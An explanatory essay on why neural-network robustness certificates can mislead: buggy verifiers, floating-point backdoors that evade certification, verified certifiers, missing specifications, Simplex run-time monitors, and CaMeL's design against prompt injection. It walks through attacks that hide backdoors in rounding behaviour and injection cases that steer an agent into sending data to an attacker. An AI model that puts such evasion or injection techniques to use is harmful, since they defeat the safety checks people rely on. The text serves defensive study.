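A certificate can provide less assurance about a running system than it appears to. The tool that issued it may contain bugs, and the deployed network may not compute exactly the function that the tool analysed. Even a valid certificate may not guarantee what the people relying on the system need.

### Errors in the tools

A verifier is a complicated program, so the maxim applies to it too. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools.

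| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest across many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include invalid and missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Such errors do little harm because a counterexample is easy to check. A false proof is more dangerous because it goes undetected until somebody finds a real counterexample.

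Excluding Agate, 140 of the remaining 180 errors occurred on safeNLP, which supplied only about a third of the cases and has some of the smallest networks. The errors therefore reflect the tools' complexity more than the networks' size.

The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or somebody knows the answer in advance. In 2023 the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this episode as a reason to build tests with known answers.

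Researchers trained 26 networks to misclassify a total of 206 inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. The wrong label wins by only a small margin at each chosen input, so ordinary attacks rarely find these counterexamples. The researchers discarded any that a stronger attack found. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for one of the remaining cases must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team contributed a version of the test to the competition, and in 2026 the team's tool gave one wrong answer on it.

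Rounding makes some cases hard to judge. Suppose a score must stay below 0.6 and its true maximum is 0.59995. A tool that proves the score stays below 0.6 is correct. But earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so another tool could submit the input that scores 0.59995 as a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is accepted and refutes any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference run also rounds its numbers.

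### Ideal numbers and rounded numbers

Most specialised verifiers ignore the rounding in a deployed network's arithmetic, and Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this in 2021. They searched for inputs whose distance from the point where the label changes was almost exactly the radius being verified. A complete verifier had certified some of these inputs even though the running network could be fooled within that radius. In the same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting rounding errors in a verifier's optimisation software. The attack did not work on verifiers that relied only on bound propagation.

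In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found an attack that works even if the verifier allows for its own rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because representable numbers of that size are two apart and the 1 is rounded away. In 64-bit arithmetic, it equals 1. They built this sum into a neuron, so that its output depends on the computer's precision, and connected the neuron to a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. The network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

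Other versions detect the order of additions. Adding 512 ones, then adding and subtracting 2²⁴, gives 512. Starting with 2²⁴, adding the ones and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. One of the backdoored networks got almost every image wrong when a graphics processor handled them one at a time, but was 98.11% accurate when it handled them ten at a time.

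None of the eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested detected the precision backdoor or the hardest of the order-based backdoors. That last backdoor never activated in the environments they tried, so it is more a warning than a working attack. All these attacks also require someone to plant the weights.

On a predictable machine, a bound-propagation verifier could close the gap between certificate and deployed system by following the machine's precision, rounding rules and order of operations. Many deployed systems are not predictable in this way, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst possible order of operations is NP-hard. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* adds that the standard file formats for exchanging networks omit implementation details that such a verifier would need.

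### Certifiers that people can check

One remedy for buggy verifiers is to have them write proofs that a small checker can test, as with AI-written software proofs. Some neural network verifiers already do this, and Ladner and colleagues want to require such proofs eventually. Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing proof system works only with a particular verifier. A proof must also cover every case the verifier split the problem into, so it can be very long when there are many. Unless it accounts for rounding, it applies only to an ideal network that computes with exact arithmetic.

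Another remedy is to prove that the certifier itself is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for a method that computes a Lipschitz constant once and then uses it to certify each answer. They first found three flaws in an earlier program for the same task.

The first came from a precaution against dividing by zero. The program added a billionth to a number that was sometimes smaller than that, which made the Lipschitz constant too low for layers with small weights. An attacker could repeatedly halve the weights in one layer and double those in the next, which shrinks the computed constant without changing the network's answers. This produced the program's false certificates for MNIST at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

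The second flaw made the program certify any answer in which all the scores were equal, although the slightest change can break a tie. The third was a rounding error that gave networks with extremely small weights a Lipschitz constant of zero, and therefore an unlimited radius.

The replacement program calculates with exact fractions, and the program verifier Dafny checked the proof that it never certifies a fragile answer. The program also approaches each layer's constant from above, so stopping early is safe. For example, if a layer doubles one number and leaves another unchanged, its true constant is 2. The square root of the sum of its squared weights is √5, or 2.236. Multiplying the weight matrix by its own transpose squares the two factors, giving 4 and 1. The same calculation on the new matrix gives √17, and the square root of that is 2.031. Another round gives 2.001.

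On one MNIST network, the certifier that had been proved correct certified 95.74% of answers at an L2 radius of 0.3, almost as many as the older program's 95.76%. Arithmetic with exact fractions was slow, so computing the constants for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. After that, each answer took about eight milliseconds.

The proof covers the certifier, not any particular network, so certifying a larger network of the same type takes more computation but no new proof about the software. The certifier currently handles only plain ReLU networks without bias terms.

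The certifier also assumes that the network computes with exact numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether that assumption matters in practice. For three networks from the earlier work, run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, false certificates existed only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual radii found no false certificate for any test image.

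Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors that the cancellation doesn't remove. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, Murray's search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

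Murray's solution is to demand a larger margin. If *L* is the fastest rate at which the margin can change and ε is the radius, the new test is

margin > *L* · ε + *E*,

where *E* limits the effect of rounding on the original input and on every other input within the radius. On five of six networks, this reduced the share of certified answers by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% when Murray measured some of the rounding error with a more precise run instead of assuming the worst.

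Network size was not the main reason for the large loss on CIFAR-10, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.2 points. CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers involved. Width did have some effect on a physics task, where making the layers eight times as wide raised the loss from 0.4 to 5.9 points, although measuring the errors kept the loss to 1.4 points or less.

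At 16-bit precision the method certified nothing. The bound on a sum's rounding error is useful only if the number of terms multiplied by the unit of rounding is far below 1. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, that product is 3,072 × 2⁻¹¹ = 1.5. Wider layers increase it further, and operators often run large networks at 16 bits or fewer. Some processors add 16-bit products at 32-bit precision, which could make a useful bound possible, but Murray leaves that to future work. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics behind the new certifier, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

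### What nobody can specify

Even a flawless certificate guarantees only the property it specifies, and local robustness does not require correct answers. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate can therefore apply to a wrong answer. If a network confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every image within the radius.

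Murray's results indicate how often certificates are issued for wrong answers. Under the assumption of exact arithmetic, the CIFAR-10 network received certificates for 46.1% of the test images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified. About 22% of the certificates were for wrong answers. On the physics task the figure was 24%, and on MNIST it was under half a percent. Researchers can remove these cases from their results because they know the right labels, but an operator of a running system usually doesn't know them.

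The seL4 group could prove its kernel correct because the kernel's designers decided what it should do and wrote that down. The designers of a pedestrian detector can't decide what counts as a pedestrian, because that depends on the world, so researchers who verify neural networks replace the property people want with one they can state.

In the competition's object-detection benchmark, for example, the property is that after a small change to the image, the network still outputs at least one box for the same object with enough confidence. This would hold even if the object was never there, and it doesn't rule out false alarms elsewhere in the image.

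The substitution goes further with language. One of the two networks in safeNLP comes from research on chatbots that give harmful medical advice. Its designers took sentences from one class, produced variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, they found the smallest box containing all its variants. The property is that a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the box.

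A proof of this property does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any paraphrase that falls outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence. The best tools found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but we cannot tell from that figure alone how many would matter to a patient. No one has a formal statement of "gives harmless advice" against which to check these proofs and counterexamples.

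Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities such as position and speed. In another competition benchmark, cersyve, networks mark out a safe region for a controlled machine. A verifier must show that every state in the region obeys the safety rules and that the machine can never leave the region once inside. The property covers the machine's whole range of states, not just small changes around test examples. α,β-CROWN proved the property in six of the 12 cases and refuted it in the other six. However, the systems have only two to six state variables, and a proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that the equations describing its motion are accurate.

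### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers can use a proved safe region to limit a component that they cannot verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple monitor tracks the machine's state. If the machine is about to leave the region from which a simple backup controller can keep it safe, the monitor switches control to the backup.

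Suppose a learned controller drives a car at up to 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and a monitor can switch to a backup that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the obstacle is about 42 metres away, plus an allowance for measurement error. The safety argument depends on the brakes, the monitor and the distance sensor, but not on the learned controller, so it stays the same if someone replaces the controller with a network a thousand times as large.

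Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the older, better-understood control laws of the 747. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes over from the human pilot, the complex component in this case, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns control after pulling up. In 2017, ASTM International published F3269, a standard for applying the method to aircraft functions too complex for conventional certification.

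The monitor needs trustworthy information, which is often the hardest part. If a neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, the network is back in the trusted computing base, and its missing specification becomes a problem again. Radar can measure the distance without a network but may not distinguish a child from a drifting plastic bag, so a cautious monitor would brake for both. The guarantee reduces performance whenever the backup intervenes unnecessarily, and frequent interventions can make the complex controller pointless.

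Some tasks also have no safe fallback. A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a system that gives medical advice may do harm by refusing to answer.

### Limiting what an agent may do

A similar design, called CaMeL, protects language-model agents from instructions planted in the text they read. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that the model would sometimes follow a planted instruction and built a conventional program around the model to limit the damage.

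Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document, and sends it. A second model reads the notes and extracts the details, but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.

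Because the first model never receives the notes, text in them cannot add a step to the program. It can still cause the second model to extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter therefore labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything computed from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the policy allows the document to go only to people who already have access, the interpreter blocks the email to the attacker or asks the user for approval.

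On AgentDojo, a set of email, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The first version of the paper reported 67%. The protection also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some tasks fail because of the design. A user may want the agent to follow the instructions in an email, but the first model cannot plan those steps without reading the email.

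The method reduces performance more when an agent has to react to what it sees. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Hanna Foerster and colleagues applied it to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner has to write a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before seeing anything untrustworthy. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. They also described an attack that the plan alone does not prevent. An attacker can change what appears on the screen to steer the agent into a branch of the plan that is wrong for the situation.

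That attack shows the limit of all these designs. They can guarantee that a system takes only permitted actions, for example that it never sends a private file to a stranger, but they cannot guarantee that it chooses well among them. Debenedetti and colleagues state that CaMeL does not prevent a planted sentence from making the agent summarise an email wrongly, because a false summary breaks no rule about where data may go. The user's request must also be trustworthy, since the planner follows it.

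The guarantee depends on the interpreter, the tools and the policies, none of which has to grow when the model does. But an agent with more functions needs more policies. The number of rules grows in proportion to the number of tools if each tool needs one rule, and with the square of the number of tools if the rules have to cover every pair between which data might pass. Someone also has to decide what each rule should permit. Rules that are too strict produce constant requests for approval, which users may learn to grant without reading.
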